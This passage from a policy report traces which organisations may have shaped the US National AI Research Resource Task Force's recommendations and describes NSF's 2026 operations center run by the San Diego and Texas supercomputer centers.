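- Ethical review was in the working group's slides three months before the second round of comments opened, and guests had discussed it in December and April. Anthropic had raised it in writing before any of them, in 2021.

The venture capital waiver is harder to explain without the public comments, because Congress had not asked for it and it fixes a narrow problem that few people outside start-up finance would notice. Engine, another business group, or one of the task force members who had run companies may have prompted it. The note attached to the waiver explains what it does but not who suggested it.

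Several organisations could also influence the Task Force in more than one way. Stanford HAI had earlier campaigned for the resource, commented in both rounds, and had Fei-Fei Li on the Task Force. The Data Foundation, which promotes the use of public data, commented on the interim report, and its staff member Nick Hart was one of 20 specialists whom the members consulted outside the public meetings. An idea from either organisation could have reached the plan through its written comments or through these other channels, which may have been quicker.

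### What NSF built

The NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 company and non-profit partners, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). That month NSF announced a permanent operations center to run the national portal, oversee the suppliers of computing and data, train users and take over suitable work from the pilot. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California, San Diego, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin will operate it. In practice this settles several of the old disputes. NSF is the lead agency, companies are among the suppliers, and the operator is outside the federal government, though it is made up of two state universities rather than a private body. Both universities had a member on the Task Force,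 and three people from the San Diego centre had briefed or advised it. The job therefore went to organisations close to the planning, but this is not proof of favouritism, because few American institutions run computing on this scale.

Events have not followed the plan's order. The Task Force wanted Congress to pass a law first, with $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028, and expected the pilot to wind down once the NAIRR was fully working in its second year. The pilot began well before there was an operator. Jamison describes the center as NSF's initiative and does not mention an authorising law, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Congress has passed the Task Force's bill or one like it.
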